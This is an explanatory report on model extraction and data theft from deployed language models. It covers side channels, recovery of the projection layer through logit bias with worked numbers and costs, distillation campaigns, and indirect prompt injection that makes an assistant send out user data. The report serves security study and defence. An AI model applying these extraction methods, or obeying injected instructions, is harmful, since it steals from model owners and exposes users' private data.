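# Model extraction and data theft from deployed AI systems through channels other than ordinary outputs

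## What can be taken from a deployed model besides its answers?

Model extraction is the recovery of a machine-learning model's weights, architecture or behaviour by someone the owner has not given them to. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine what the model does, and anyone who has them can run it. Related attacks target data instead, either the text the developers trained the model on or the private material its users put into it. All of these attacks can succeed without the model giving a wrong or harmful answer.

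Model extraction predates modern chatbots. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) credit the first model-stealing attacks to Tramèr and colleagues, who copied models from several online prediction services. Some of those models were logistic regressions and decision trees, which are much smaller than modern language models. Many of the most valuable language models now run on servers that their owners control or rent, and customers reach them through an API, the interface through which programs send requests and receive responses. In *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) say that companies usually sell access to a model rather than the model itself because they have spent heavily on it.

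### The path of a request

The provider's software splits the text of a request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with a number. *How does LLM inference work*, a handbook from the software vendor Modular, shows the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog." split into ten tokens, including one for the full stop.

The later steps vary between providers, but vLLM, an open-source engine for serving models, is a fair guide to them. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* traces a request through it. An API server passes the token numbers to whichever copy of the engine has the lightest load. A scheduler there queues the request and chooses which customers' requests to run together at each step. The model is loaded onto accelerators, the graphics chips or similar processors that do the arithmetic, and a large model is split across several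 of them.

The prompt goes through the model first, in one pass or in chunks if it is long. At the last position in the text the network produces a list of numbers called the hidden state, *h*. A final layer, the projection layer, multiplies it by a matrix *W* to give one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, *z* = *Wh*. The engine turns them into probabilities,

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*),

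where the temperature *T* sets how strongly the likeliest tokens dominate, and draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The new token joins the text, the model runs again to produce the next one, and so on until the reply reaches a stopping condition. In streaming mode the server sends tokens out as they appear, which is why a chatbot's reply seems to type itself.

Some by-products of this process are more useful to an attacker than to a customer. The API can return log probabilities (the logarithms of the *p*ᵢ above) along with the text. Anyone who can time the connection can measure the delay before the first token and the gaps between later ones. The engine also keeps a key-value cache, which stores intermediate results so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new token. By default, vLLM shares this cache across requests. If two prompts begin with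 the same text, the engine reuses the stored results in blocks of 16 tokens, so the second reply starts sooner. A person who times that reply might learn that somebody else recently sent the same opening. Gordic describes an optional value, called a cache salt, that restricts reuse to requests with the same salt.

Logs can also be taken. Vassilev and colleagues sensibly recommend that deployers monitor and log user activity to catch attacks, but this means users' words are stored in another place.

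Encryption covers only part of this path. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that the arithmetic needs the real values of the inputs, outputs and weights. A provider can encrypt them on disk and on the network, but they must be decrypted before the computation starts. Techniques for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged them too immature for inference at this scale.

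### The assets and the routes

The weights are the most complete thing an attacker can take. The architecture is the layout of the computation, such as the number of layers or the length of *h*. It is worth less alone, but someone who knows both the weights and the architecture can mount stronger attacks of other kinds. A rival can also copy a model's abilities without either, by training another model on its outputs. This is called distillation, or adversarial distillation when the first model's owner forbids it. Many models also generate a reasoning trace, which is working text that comes before the answer, and most leading providers hide it.

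A model's weights store some specific passages of training text that someone can later recover, which is called memorisation. Users' data covers prompts, uploaded files and replies, plus anything an assistant can open on a user's behalf, such as a mailbox. Businesses that build on a model also have a secret, the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions they place ahead of the user's text. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) also lists the developer's methods and know-how as worth protecting. These are spread over code, documents and people's heads, so a deployed model is seldom the easiest place to get them.

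Burglary aside, attackers have three routes to these assets.

A side channel is a physical or timing effect of a computation, such as packet size, delay or power use, that reveals something about the computation. The 2025 survey *Beyond Data Privacy* sorts the side channels used against chatbots into inference timing, cache timing and packet length.

API abuse means sending valid requests for purposes the provider did not intend. A customer might calculate part of the model's weights from its responses, collect answers to train another model (distillation), or get the model to reproduce memorised text. In a variant called indirect prompt injection, the attacker doesn't need an account. They plant instructions in a web page or an email, and when a user's assistant reads them, it sends the user's data out through its own tools.

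Statistical inference estimates a hidden fact from how a model responds. The standard case is membership inference, which means deciding whether a particular record was in the training data. If a model was trained on patients with a rare disease, confirming that someone's record was included reveals that they have the disease.

The routes overlap, so it isn't worth drawing strict boundaries between them. A customer who times the responses to her own requests, for example, is using both the API and a side channel.

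### What counts as an ordinary output

An ordinary output is the answer that the provider intends the model to return to the user who asked. Packet sizes are not ordinary outputs, since nobody sends them as an answer. A message that an assistant posts to a stranger's server is not one either, because the stranger is not the user who asked. Log probabilities are harder to classify, because the provider chose to return them in the response but they are hardly part of the answer.

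Distillation and memorised text are harder to classify, because both come through ordinary answers. In Zhao and colleagues' formal definition of an extraction attack, the attacker picks prompts *x*, records the target's outputs *M*(*x*), and looks for the substitute model *M*′ that minimises the total mismatch between *M*′(*x*) and *M*(*x*). The attacker needs nothing from the service except outputs it would give any customer. Memorised text also appears in the model's ordinary responses to prompts.

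These cases differ from normal use in the content taken. Ten thousand answers together can convey an ability that the provider did not intend to pass on through any one of them, and a reply that completes a sentence with a stranger's phone number reveals a training record. This distinction covers both cases, but it depends on what the provider intended. The same ten thousand answers might come from a customer legitimately testing the product, and no single answer would show which it was.

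### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers traditionally try to protect confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody alters anything) and availability (the service stays up). Public discussion of AI failures tends to focus on integrity, because a manipulated model gives visibly bad answers. Theft can breach confidentiality without affecting integrity or availability.

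An intruder who breaks into a bank's server can copy the weights of its fraud-detection model. The trade publication SecurityWeek, covering RAND's work on protecting weights, reported that an advanced attacker can do this without altering the original file, possibly without anyone noticing, and can then study the copy to learn how the model spots fraud. The bank's own model still flags the same transactions with the same accuracy and speed, so comparing its answers before and after the theft would not reveal it. The theft is a complete loss of confidentiality, and it may also lead to an integrity problem months later, when the thief designs payments that evade the model. The distinction between copying a model and altering its behavior also matters in law, because the EU AI Act's security requirement refers to attempts to alter a system's use, outputs or performance.

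### Where the attacker stands

A paying customer has what Vassilev and colleagues call query access. An API that returns log probabilities, or lets customers adjust the scores of chosen tokens, reveals more than a chat window does. An attack using query access is black-box if the attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works internally, and white-box if the attacker knows everything, with other cases falling in between. Someone who can only edit a document that the model will later read has resource control, which is enough to plant instructions as described above.

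An eavesdropper at an internet provider or on the user's Wi-Fi network cannot read encrypted traffic but can see the size and timing of its packets, even without an account on the AI service. *Whisper Leak* (2025) uses this information from a streamed reply to infer the topic of the user's prompt.

An attacker with closer access may run a program on the same machine as the model, which is enough for some hardware attacks even without special privileges. The company that owns the machine has far more privileges. Cohere, which sells hosted models, notes in its *Security Model* documentation that the infrastructure provider can ordinarily read anything in the host's memory. The exception is confidential computing, where the hardware isolates a workload's memory even from the operating system. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that the model's owner, the user and the service provider each distrust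 the other two, which seems the right starting point when three organisations share one computation.

Someone with physical access to the hardware can measure its power draw or electromagnetic emissions, or attack its memory chips. In a data centre, that person would be an insider or an intruder, but when a model runs on a phone, it can be the phone's owner. Zhao and colleagues identify such devices as especially exposed to attempts to recover a model's weights and structure.

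An attacker's skill and money matter as well as their position. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the security company's summary of a report it co-wrote with RAND, identifies 38 distinct ways to attack weights and rates how feasible each would be for attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states.

### The NIST taxonomy

Vassilev and colleagues' report, NIST AI 100-2, is the closest the field has to a common vocabulary. It separates predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, from generative AI, which produces content. Within each, it sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The goals are availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise. Generative AI has a fourth, misuse enablement, which means getting around the restrictions on what a model will produce.

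The taxonomy classifies everything it covers on this subject as privacy compromise. The label is misleading to outsiders, since the category includes the theft of a company's weights as well as leaks about people. Vassilev and colleagues concede that the traditional cybersecurity term would be "confidentiality", but they keep "privacy" because researchers in their field use it.

For predictive AI there are four classes of privacy attack:

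- data reconstruction, which recovers the content of training records;
- membership inference;
- property inference, which recovers a fact about the training set as a whole, such as the share of records with some sensitive attribute;
- model extraction, whether by algebra on the responses, by learning methods that choose informative queries, or by side channels.

The list for generative AI is longer. It again includes membership inference, along with data extraction, which covers sensitive training text and other information the model has processed. Prompt extraction targets system prompts and other hidden context. Two more entries concern users. One is leaking information from their interactions with the model, and the other is compromising connected resources, as when an injected instruction makes an email assistant forward messages to an attacker. Besides these losses, the list also includes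 techniques that cause them, such as prompt injection and backdoor poisoning.

The taxonomy is incomplete as a checklist for leaks. Its index lists model extraction only under predictive AI, although the body of the report also discusses extraction from commercial language models, including the recovery of a projection layer. The taxonomy has no entry for an eavesdropper who infers a user's topic from encrypted traffic. It deliberately leaves attacks on the platform underneath a model to ordinary cybersecurity taxonomies, so the copied file in the bank example has no entry either. Terms also differ between works. Zhao and colleagues count the recovery of training data as a kind of model extraction, whereas NIST treats the two separately, so a success rate for "model extraction" can refer to stealing the model or to recovering its training data.

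The table shows the main routes researchers have used to try to obtain each asset. A dash marks a pairing that has not been a main focus of this research.

| Asset | Side channel | Abuse of the API | Statistical inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Electromagnetic emissions; induced memory errors | Algebra on detailed responses | – |
| Architecture | Physical and timing measurements | Queries that expose internal dimensions | – |
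| Abilities | – | Mass querying, then distillation | – |
| Reasoning traces | – | Replay of hidden reasoning | – |
| Training data | – | Prompts that draw out memorised text | Membership and property inference |
| System prompts | Timing of shared caches | Prompts that make the model repeat its instructions | – |
| Users' data | Packet sizes, response times, shared caches | Instructions planted in material an assistant reads | Topic guesses from traffic patterns |

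## How much of a model's weights can be computed from its API?

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) treats every response from a prediction service as an equation whose unknowns are the model's weights. With enough equations, an attacker can solve for every weight in some small models. For large language models, such equations have so far yielded one layer and some estimates of overall size.

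### Solving for a small model

The simplest target is a logistic regression, which turns *d* input numbers into the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. It computes

*p* = σ(*w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*_d*x*_d + *b*), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^−*t*).

The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Its inverse is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so an attacker who receives *p* can apply the inverse to get a linear equation in the weights. There are *d* + 1 unknowns (the *w*s and the constant *b*), so *d* + 1 queries are enough, provided that none of the resulting equations can be derived from the others.

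Suppose a lender scores applicants on two inputs, with weights 2 and −1 and a constant of 0.5. The attacker knows none of these numbers and sends three queries.

| Inputs (*x*₁, *x*₂) | Probability returned | ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | *b* = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 | *w*₁ + *b* = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | *w*₂ + *b* = −0.5 |

The first row gives *b*, and subtracting it from the other two gives *w*₁ = 2 and *w*₂ = −1. The attacker now has the whole model and doesn't have to pay for any more queries. The lender's spending on data doesn't change the number of queries needed, because a model trained on a million loans has the same three unknowns as one trained on a hundred.

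On their test datasets, Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average and never more than 113, which cost less than ten cents at Google's prices at the time. They also made exact copies of two models on Amazon's live service, using 650 queries for one and 1,485 for the other. They had trained both models themselves as stand-ins for a victim's. A small neural network with 2,225 weights was harder to copy because its equations are not linear, so the researchers had to fit the weights numerically. With 11,125 queries, they got a copy that agreed with the original on 99.96% of test inputs.

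An API can make its model harder to copy by returning only the decision. The lender's three responses would then be "yes", "yes" and "no", which give an attacker very little information for solving equations. Tramèr and colleagues still copied several kinds of model to better than 99% agreement from such responses, but needed up to 100 times as many queries.

Later researchers borrowed techniques from code-breaking to recover larger networks. Their attacks target networks of ReLU neurons, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network's output forms a surface of flat pieces joined at creases, and each crease marks the inputs where one neuron switches on or off. An attacker can work out the neurons' weights, layer by layer, by probing either side of the creases. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes a version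 whose running time grows polynomially rather than exponentially with the number of neurons, and applies it to an image classifier with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million weights.

Returning only labels doesn't stop these attacks either. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) reports an attack that takes several hours on a single processor core for a network of 100,000 weights. The attack in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) recovered nearly a million weights from a network with four hidden layers. However, Ito, Miura and Todo identified a problem in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025). Some neurons are almost always on, and to recover their weights directly, the attacker has to observe them switching off, which becomes exponentially harder as the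 network gets deeper. The paper proposes a partial workaround, and *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) continues work on the label-only problem.

None of these methods works on a production language model. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons. The attacks depend on changing an input by tiny amounts, but a prompt consists of whole tokens, which can't be changed that finely. Language models also contain components that the attacks can't handle, such as attention, and mostly use different kinds of neuron from the models these attacks work on. They are orders of magnitude larger than any model researchers have extracted, and their APIs return rounded numbers. Carlini and colleagues therefore worked backward from the output instead of forward from the input.

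### The last layer of a language model

The logits are *z* = *Wh*, where the projection matrix *W* has one row for each of the *v* tokens in the vocabulary and one column for each of the *n* numbers in the hidden state *h*. This *n* is the hidden dimension, or width, of the model. In Meta's LLaMA 7B, *v* is 32,000 and *n* is 4,096.

Since *v* is much larger than *n*, the logits can't vary freely. All 32,000 of them are determined by 4,096 numbers, so every list of logits the model can produce lies in a 4,096-dimensional subspace of a 32,000-dimensional space. Similarly, a flat sheet of paper in a three-dimensional room has only two dimensions, however you tilt it.

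In a toy example, the model has a vocabulary of five tokens and a hidden dimension of 2. Three prompts produce the hidden states (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, −1). The attacker sees only the last three columns of this table.

| Token | Row of *W* (secret) | Logits, prompt 1 | Logits, prompt 2 | Logits, prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
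| D | (1, −1) | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| E | (2, 1) | 4 | 7 | 3 |

The third column is exactly the second minus the first. Any further prompt would also give a linear combination of the first two columns. However many responses the attacker collects, only two are linearly independent, so the hidden dimension must be 2.

The first two columns also reveal most of *W*. Their rows give A as (1, 3), B as (2, 1), C as (3, 4) and so on. These rows differ from the secret ones but have the same structure. In both versions, C is the sum of A and B, and E is the sum of A and C. The attacker's matrix equals *WG*, where *G* is the 2 × 2 matrix whose columns are the hidden states for the first two prompts. The attacker doesn't know *G* and can't find it from the logits. A model with last layer *WG*, and earlier layers adjusted to produce *G*⁻¹*h* instead of *h*, would give the same logits for every prompt, because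 (*WG*)(*G*⁻¹*h*) = *Wh*.

In a real model the columns are never exact mixtures of each other, because every number is rounded. Carlini and colleagues therefore stack the responses into a large matrix *Q* and take its singular value decomposition, *Q* = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ. This factorisation finds the independent directions in a table of numbers and gives each a size, called a singular value. Directions that come from the model have large singular values and those created by rounding have tiny ones, so the hidden dimension is the number of values before the sudden drop. The product *U*Σ is the recovered matrix *WG*.

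The attack was first tested on six open models whose hidden dimensions are public. For five of them, including LLaMA 65B with its 8,192 dimensions, the estimate was exact or off by one. For GPT-2 Small, which officially has 768 dimensions, the estimate was 757, because the model's hidden states use only 757 directions at its normal numerical precision.

### From five log probabilities to a whole matrix

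No commercial API that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned all the logits. OpenAI's returned log probabilities for the five most likely tokens and offered logit bias, a setting that lets customers add a number of their choice to the logits of particular tokens, for instance to stop a chatbot from using a certain word. Customers could recover the full list of logits by combining these two features. They could boost four unlikely tokens into the top five, compare their log probabilities with that of a fixed reference token, and subtract the boost. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, completing the list for one prompt takes 25,000 short queries.

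OpenAI gave the researchers permission to try this on five of its models. The table shows what they found and paid, with estimates for the matrices they chose not to extract.

| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the whole matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
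| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were right and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. Extracting the two complete matrices, for ada and babbage, cost $16 in total, and they matched the real weights almost perfectly once the researchers corrected for *G*. The paper's headline estimate of under $2,000 for GPT-3.5-turbo applies to the "instruct" version. The chat version would have cost four times as much.

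The projection matrix *W* is a small share of a model's weights. In LLaMA 7B, it holds 32,000 × 4,096 numbers, or about 131 million, which is a little under 2% of the model's 7 billion weights. In LLaMA 65B, it holds 262 million, or only 0.4%. The share tends to fall as models grow, because *W* grows in proportion to the hidden dimension *n* while each of the other layers grows roughly with *n*², and larger models also have more layers. A larger vocabulary raises the share. Llama 3 70B has 128,256 tokens and a hidden dimension of 8,192, so its matrix has about 1.05 billion numbers, or 1.5% of the total.

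The attack doesn't fully determine even that layer, since *G* leaves *n*² values unknown (about 17 million for LLaMA 7B). What it recovers isn't enough to run a model. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer, and presented it as proof that an outsider could compute at least some precise weights of a production language model. The hidden dimension is probably more useful to a competitor, because it is a clue to the model's total size.

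### Logits as a signature

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) discovered the same weakness at the same time, in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They were not bound by OpenAI's restrictions on publishing. When they tested GPT-3.5-turbo, they found that the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the true dimension was 4,096, because designers often choose powers of two, and that faulty responses had inflated the measurement. From that, they inferred that the model had about 7 billion active parameters.

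This guess looks shaky because it requires around 500 of the nearly 6,000 collected responses to be faulty. A dimension of 4,608, which is nine times 512, would fit the measurement with no faulty responses. OpenAI confirmed the dimension to Carlini and colleagues but asked them to keep it private.

Finlayson and colleagues focused more on how customers could use the result. Two models with different projection matrices have different subspaces, so a customer can tell from a complete list of logits which model produced it. They tested this on Pythia, a family of open models whose developers released many snapshots from training. An output from one snapshot fitted that snapshot's subspace and no other, not even those of the snapshots just before and after it.

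A customer could use this to check on a provider. If the logits for a prompt change but the subspace stays the same, the provider has probably edited a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the subspace changes too, the provider has updated the last layer, most likely by retraining the whole model. The same check could expose a company that resells an open model under its own name in breach of its licence. For these reasons, Finlayson and colleagues argued that providers should keep the leak as a feature. They also said that knowing the hidden dimension alone wouldn't help a competitor build a better model, which seems right.

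### What providers changed and who lost by it

Carlini and colleagues warned providers before publishing, and OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response. OpenAI's customers noticed in early March 2024. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that from March 3 logit bias still affected which token the model chose but no longer changed the returned log probabilities. A user in another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, dates the change to about March 4 and mentions that customers could now see the top 20 tokens instead of the top five.

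This blocks the original attack, because a customer can no longer raise an unlikely token into the visible results and read its score. A slower attack still works without any probabilities: the attacker adjusts the bias until the model only just picks a given token, which reveals that token's logit. Carlini and colleagues' best version needs 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query for the original attack. For a model like GPT-3.5-turbo, Finlayson and colleagues estimate that recovering the whole subspace would cost about $16,000 with an older method that doesn't use probabilities, compared with about $500 before. According to OpenAI's help pages, some models still support logit bias, so the slower attack remains possible on them in principle.

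Carlini and colleagues had listed other defences, most of which have drawbacks. Removing logit bias would break tools that use it to steer or constrain a model's writing. Adding random noise to the logits makes them less useful to everyone. Another suggestion is to pad the last layer with extra dimensions full of small random numbers, so that a 768-dimensional model appears to have 1,024 dimensions. That would mislead an attacker about the model's size without noticeably affecting its answers.

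OpenAI's newer models mostly return no log probabilities at all. Its reasoning models reject such requests with an error message, which a user quotes in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*. Microsoft's documentation for the same models on Azure lists both log probabilities and logit bias as unsupported. However, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 do return log probabilities when the customer switches reasoning off, according to a developer in *GPT-5.1/5.2*. OpenAI may have had reasons other than preventing theft for this, and forum users could only speculate about them.

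These restrictions took away features that ordinary developers used. The user who reported the March 2024 change had been using logit bias to limit the returned probabilities to a few chosen tokens, which is useful when a model must choose from a fixed set of labels. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer describes having to drop log probabilities after moving to GPT-5-mini and asks whether anyone knows another way to score the model's confidence.

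A provider that stops returning log probabilities to protect its weights also prevents auditors from using them to detect unannounced changes to a model. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, showed that anyone can detect such changes by repeatedly sending the model the single letter "x" and tracking the log probabilities of the first token of the reply. In their tests, this method detected changes as small as one step of extra training. Checking a model every hour costs about 14 cents a year, while the two methods they compared it with cost $146 and $332. They monitored 189 services for over four months and flagged 37 probable changes.

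### What current APIs still reveal

Many services still return log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues tested OpenRouter, a gateway to models from more than 60 providers, and 164 (23%) of the 710 services that responded returned them. Those included every xAI model available there and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) lists Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service as returning the top five log probabilities. Many of the other models on OpenRouter's list have openly published weights, though, so an attacker has no need to extract them.

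*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines what an attacker can learn with much less access. It assumes an API that has no logit bias and returns the log probability of only the token the model chose. The paper's attack, NightVision, sends short strings of random characters from many scripts. The model can't predict what should follow such a string, so its choices vary across a large part of the vocabulary. After enough repetitions, the same few thousand tokens have appeared at least once for almost every prompt. The attacker arranges their log probabilities in a matrix and looks for the hidden dimension as before.

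The drop in this matrix is much less sharp than in the original attack, so the results are rough. Across 32 open models with up to 30 billion parameters, the estimated hidden dimension was off by 23% on average. It was exactly right for four models and within 10% for twelve. Ellis and colleagues then estimated the number of layers and the total number of parameters by timing the model's responses to long prompts, which take longer on a deeper network. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, those estimates were off by about 50% on average.

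NightVision is also expensive, typically needing around 400 billion tokens, between 12 and 190 times the cost of the 2024 attack. Chauvin and colleagues give the price of GPT-4.1 as $3 per million input tokens, at which NightVision would cost roughly $1.2 million and yield only an approximate width. Ellis and colleagues ran their tests on their own machines, so commercial traffic and unfamiliar hardware could make the timing part less reliable. NightVision's first stage wouldn't work against a model that returns no log probabilities.

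An attacker can estimate a model's size from its answers alone. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) does this with 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity. A model can't work out an obscure fact by reasoning, so it must have stored it, and larger models can store more. Li calibrated the test on models of known size and then applied it to the main closed ones. The true size could easily be three times larger or smaller than the estimate, and Li acknowledges that guessing from what a model costs to run is more precise. The test also underestimates the size of models that refuse many questions. Restricting log probabilities would not prevent this method, because it uses only ordinary outputs.

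### Why nobody has computed a whole frontier model

Published attacks have recovered one layer of a production language model, but none has recovered all of them. Linear algebra can recover the projection layer because that layer is linear and the attacker sees its output directly. The main obstacle to recovering the earlier layers is that they involve non-linear operations, and the attacker sees their output only after later layers have transformed it. Carlini and colleagues say they see no obvious way to extend their method to layers before the last.

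Even recovering the last layer completely is hard. Most language models rescale the hidden state to a fixed length just before the projection, which places all hidden states on a sphere. Multiplying by *W* stretches the sphere into a many-dimensional ellipse. If attackers knew the ellipse's exact shape, they could eliminate about half of the unknowns in *G*. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) recovered it for a tiny model with a million parameters and a hidden dimension of 64 in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*.

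The cost becomes prohibitive for larger models. The number of outputs required grows with *n*², and the price grows faster because each output takes many queries. Finlayson and colleagues estimate about $1,000 for babbage-002, over $150,000 for GPT-3.5-turbo and over $16 million for a 70-billion-parameter model. Fitting the ellipse then takes computation that grows with *n*⁶, so going from 64 dimensions to 8,192 multiplies it by about four trillion. Extrapolating from small cases, the researchers estimate that the fit would take thousands of years on 64 processors. They warn that this figure is only a rough guide and that someone may find a faster method, but the attacker would still get only a better copy of a single layer.

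The price of queries may be a smaller obstacle than the lack of a method for computing the weights from the answers. Tramèr and colleagues' small neural network took five queries per weight. That ratio may well not hold for a model with 70 billion weights, but if it did, an attacker would need 350 billion queries. NightVision already uses about that many tokens to estimate a width. A rich enough attacker might be able to pay for enough queries to get the equations, but nobody knows how to solve them for a deep network with attention layers and rounded outputs. Until somebody does, an attacker has more promising options, such as training a copy on the model's answers or attacking the hardware that holds the weights.

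## Can a rival copy a model's abilities by querying it at scale?

A rival who can't calculate a model's weights can still train another model to answer as it does, a method called distillation. The copy has its own weights, may have a different architecture, and mostly learns the skills the rival asked about. Much distillation is legitimate. AI companies distil their large models into cheaper ones, and OpenAI offers tools that let business customers make custom versions, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The dispute is over competitors who distil a model in breach of its owner's terms, and how much they gain.

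### How a student learns from a teacher

Researchers call the model that supplies the answers the "teacher" and the model that learns from them the "student." The student's developer starts by choosing a skill and preparing prompts that exercise it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and asks for conclusions backed by complete reasoning. Any analyst might send such a prompt, but Anthropic describes receiving variations of it tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

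The developer collects the answers and discards the bad ones. For programming and mathematics, running the code or checking the result is often enough to identify them. For other subjects, the developer can ask the teacher model to find errors and duplicates.

Next comes fine-tuning. For a prompt *x* and a teacher's answer made up of the tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

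loss = −Σₜ ln *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁),

where *p* is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. If the teacher wrote "because" at a point where the student gave that word a probability of 0.1, the word adds 2.3 to the loss. Once the student's probability has risen to 0.6, it adds only 0.5. If the API also returns log probabilities, the student can learn from the tokens that the teacher nearly chose, so restricting them makes distillation less efficient. It doesn't prevent distillation, because the text alone is enough.

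The teacher can also grade the student's work in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its better attempts. Suppose the student writes four solutions to a problem and the teacher scores them 9, 6, 5 and 4 out of 10, for an average of 6. In one common method, training makes the first solution more likely and the last two less likely, according to how far each score is from the average. A weak grader is enough for simple sums, but CNAS points out that judging whether a whole codebase has been correctly converted to another programming language takes a very capable one. Because the student learns from its own writing and the teacher contributes only scores, a later search of the student's training data might find none of the teacher's prose.

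### What transfers

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from one of the Chinese laboratories that American companies accuse of such copying, compares two ways of improving the same open model, a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen. The model scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, after reinforcement learning on its own attempts, and 72.6% after fine-tuning on material from DeepSeek's own, much larger R1.

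Surprisingly few examples can be enough. Muennighoff and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, fine-tuned another 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from one of Google's Gemini models. The Qwen model's score on the same competition rose from 27% to 50%. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. Earlier training had probably covered most of the mathematics, with the new examples training the model to work at greater length and check its answers.

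Knowledge that the student lacks is harder to transfer. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande and colleagues, 2023) trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. The students picked up ChatGPT's confident style, and human raters liked their answers, but they closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the training examples didn't cover well. Those students had at most 13 billion parameters, so the result may understate how much the large models that Chinese laboratories train now could learn this way.

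Some traits transfer only between models that share a base model. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues made a teacher model prefer owls and had it write lists of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, but only if it had the same base model as the teacher. A rival with a different base model should therefore not expect to copy a teacher's hidden preferences this way.

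Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, but it gives no measurements. The warning is plausible because a distilled model learns to refuse dangerous requests only if its developer collects refusals from the original or trains it to refuse separately.

### The campaigns of 2024 to 2026

American companies began publishing detailed accusations in February 2026. Google's Threat Intelligence Group described one campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to draw out Gemini's reasoning. Google called the actors "commercially motivated" and named no group, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*. OpenAI wrote to Congress the same month, saying it does not let others use its outputs to build imitation frontier models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports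 that OpenAI, like Anthropic, blamed firms based in China.

Anthropic gave the most specific account, accusing three laboratories of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated the total at 150 to 400 billion tokens, a figure CNAS cites, or roughly 9,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The last column below applies that rate to each laboratory.

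| Laboratory | Exchanges | Main targets | Anthropic's grounds for attribution | Implied tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically safe rewrites | Request metadata traced to specific researchers | 1.4–3.8 billion |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, computer use, vision | Metadata that matched senior staff's public profiles | 32–85 billion |
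| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use | Metadata, infrastructure and the firm's product timetable | 120–325 billion |

Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three attributions and said that other companies had seen some of the same actors. It described its evidence but didn't publish the records, so outsiders can't check the evidence. Even if a laboratory's staff sent the prompts, that doesn't prove the answers were used to train a particular model.

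Some of MiniMax's traffic might have been ordinary programming. US security agencies say the company also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to develop its own software. Anthropic noticed that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of release, but many legitimate programmers switch that quickly. Anthropic's stronger evidence is the volume, repetition and narrow focus of the prompts, which it says differed from normal use.

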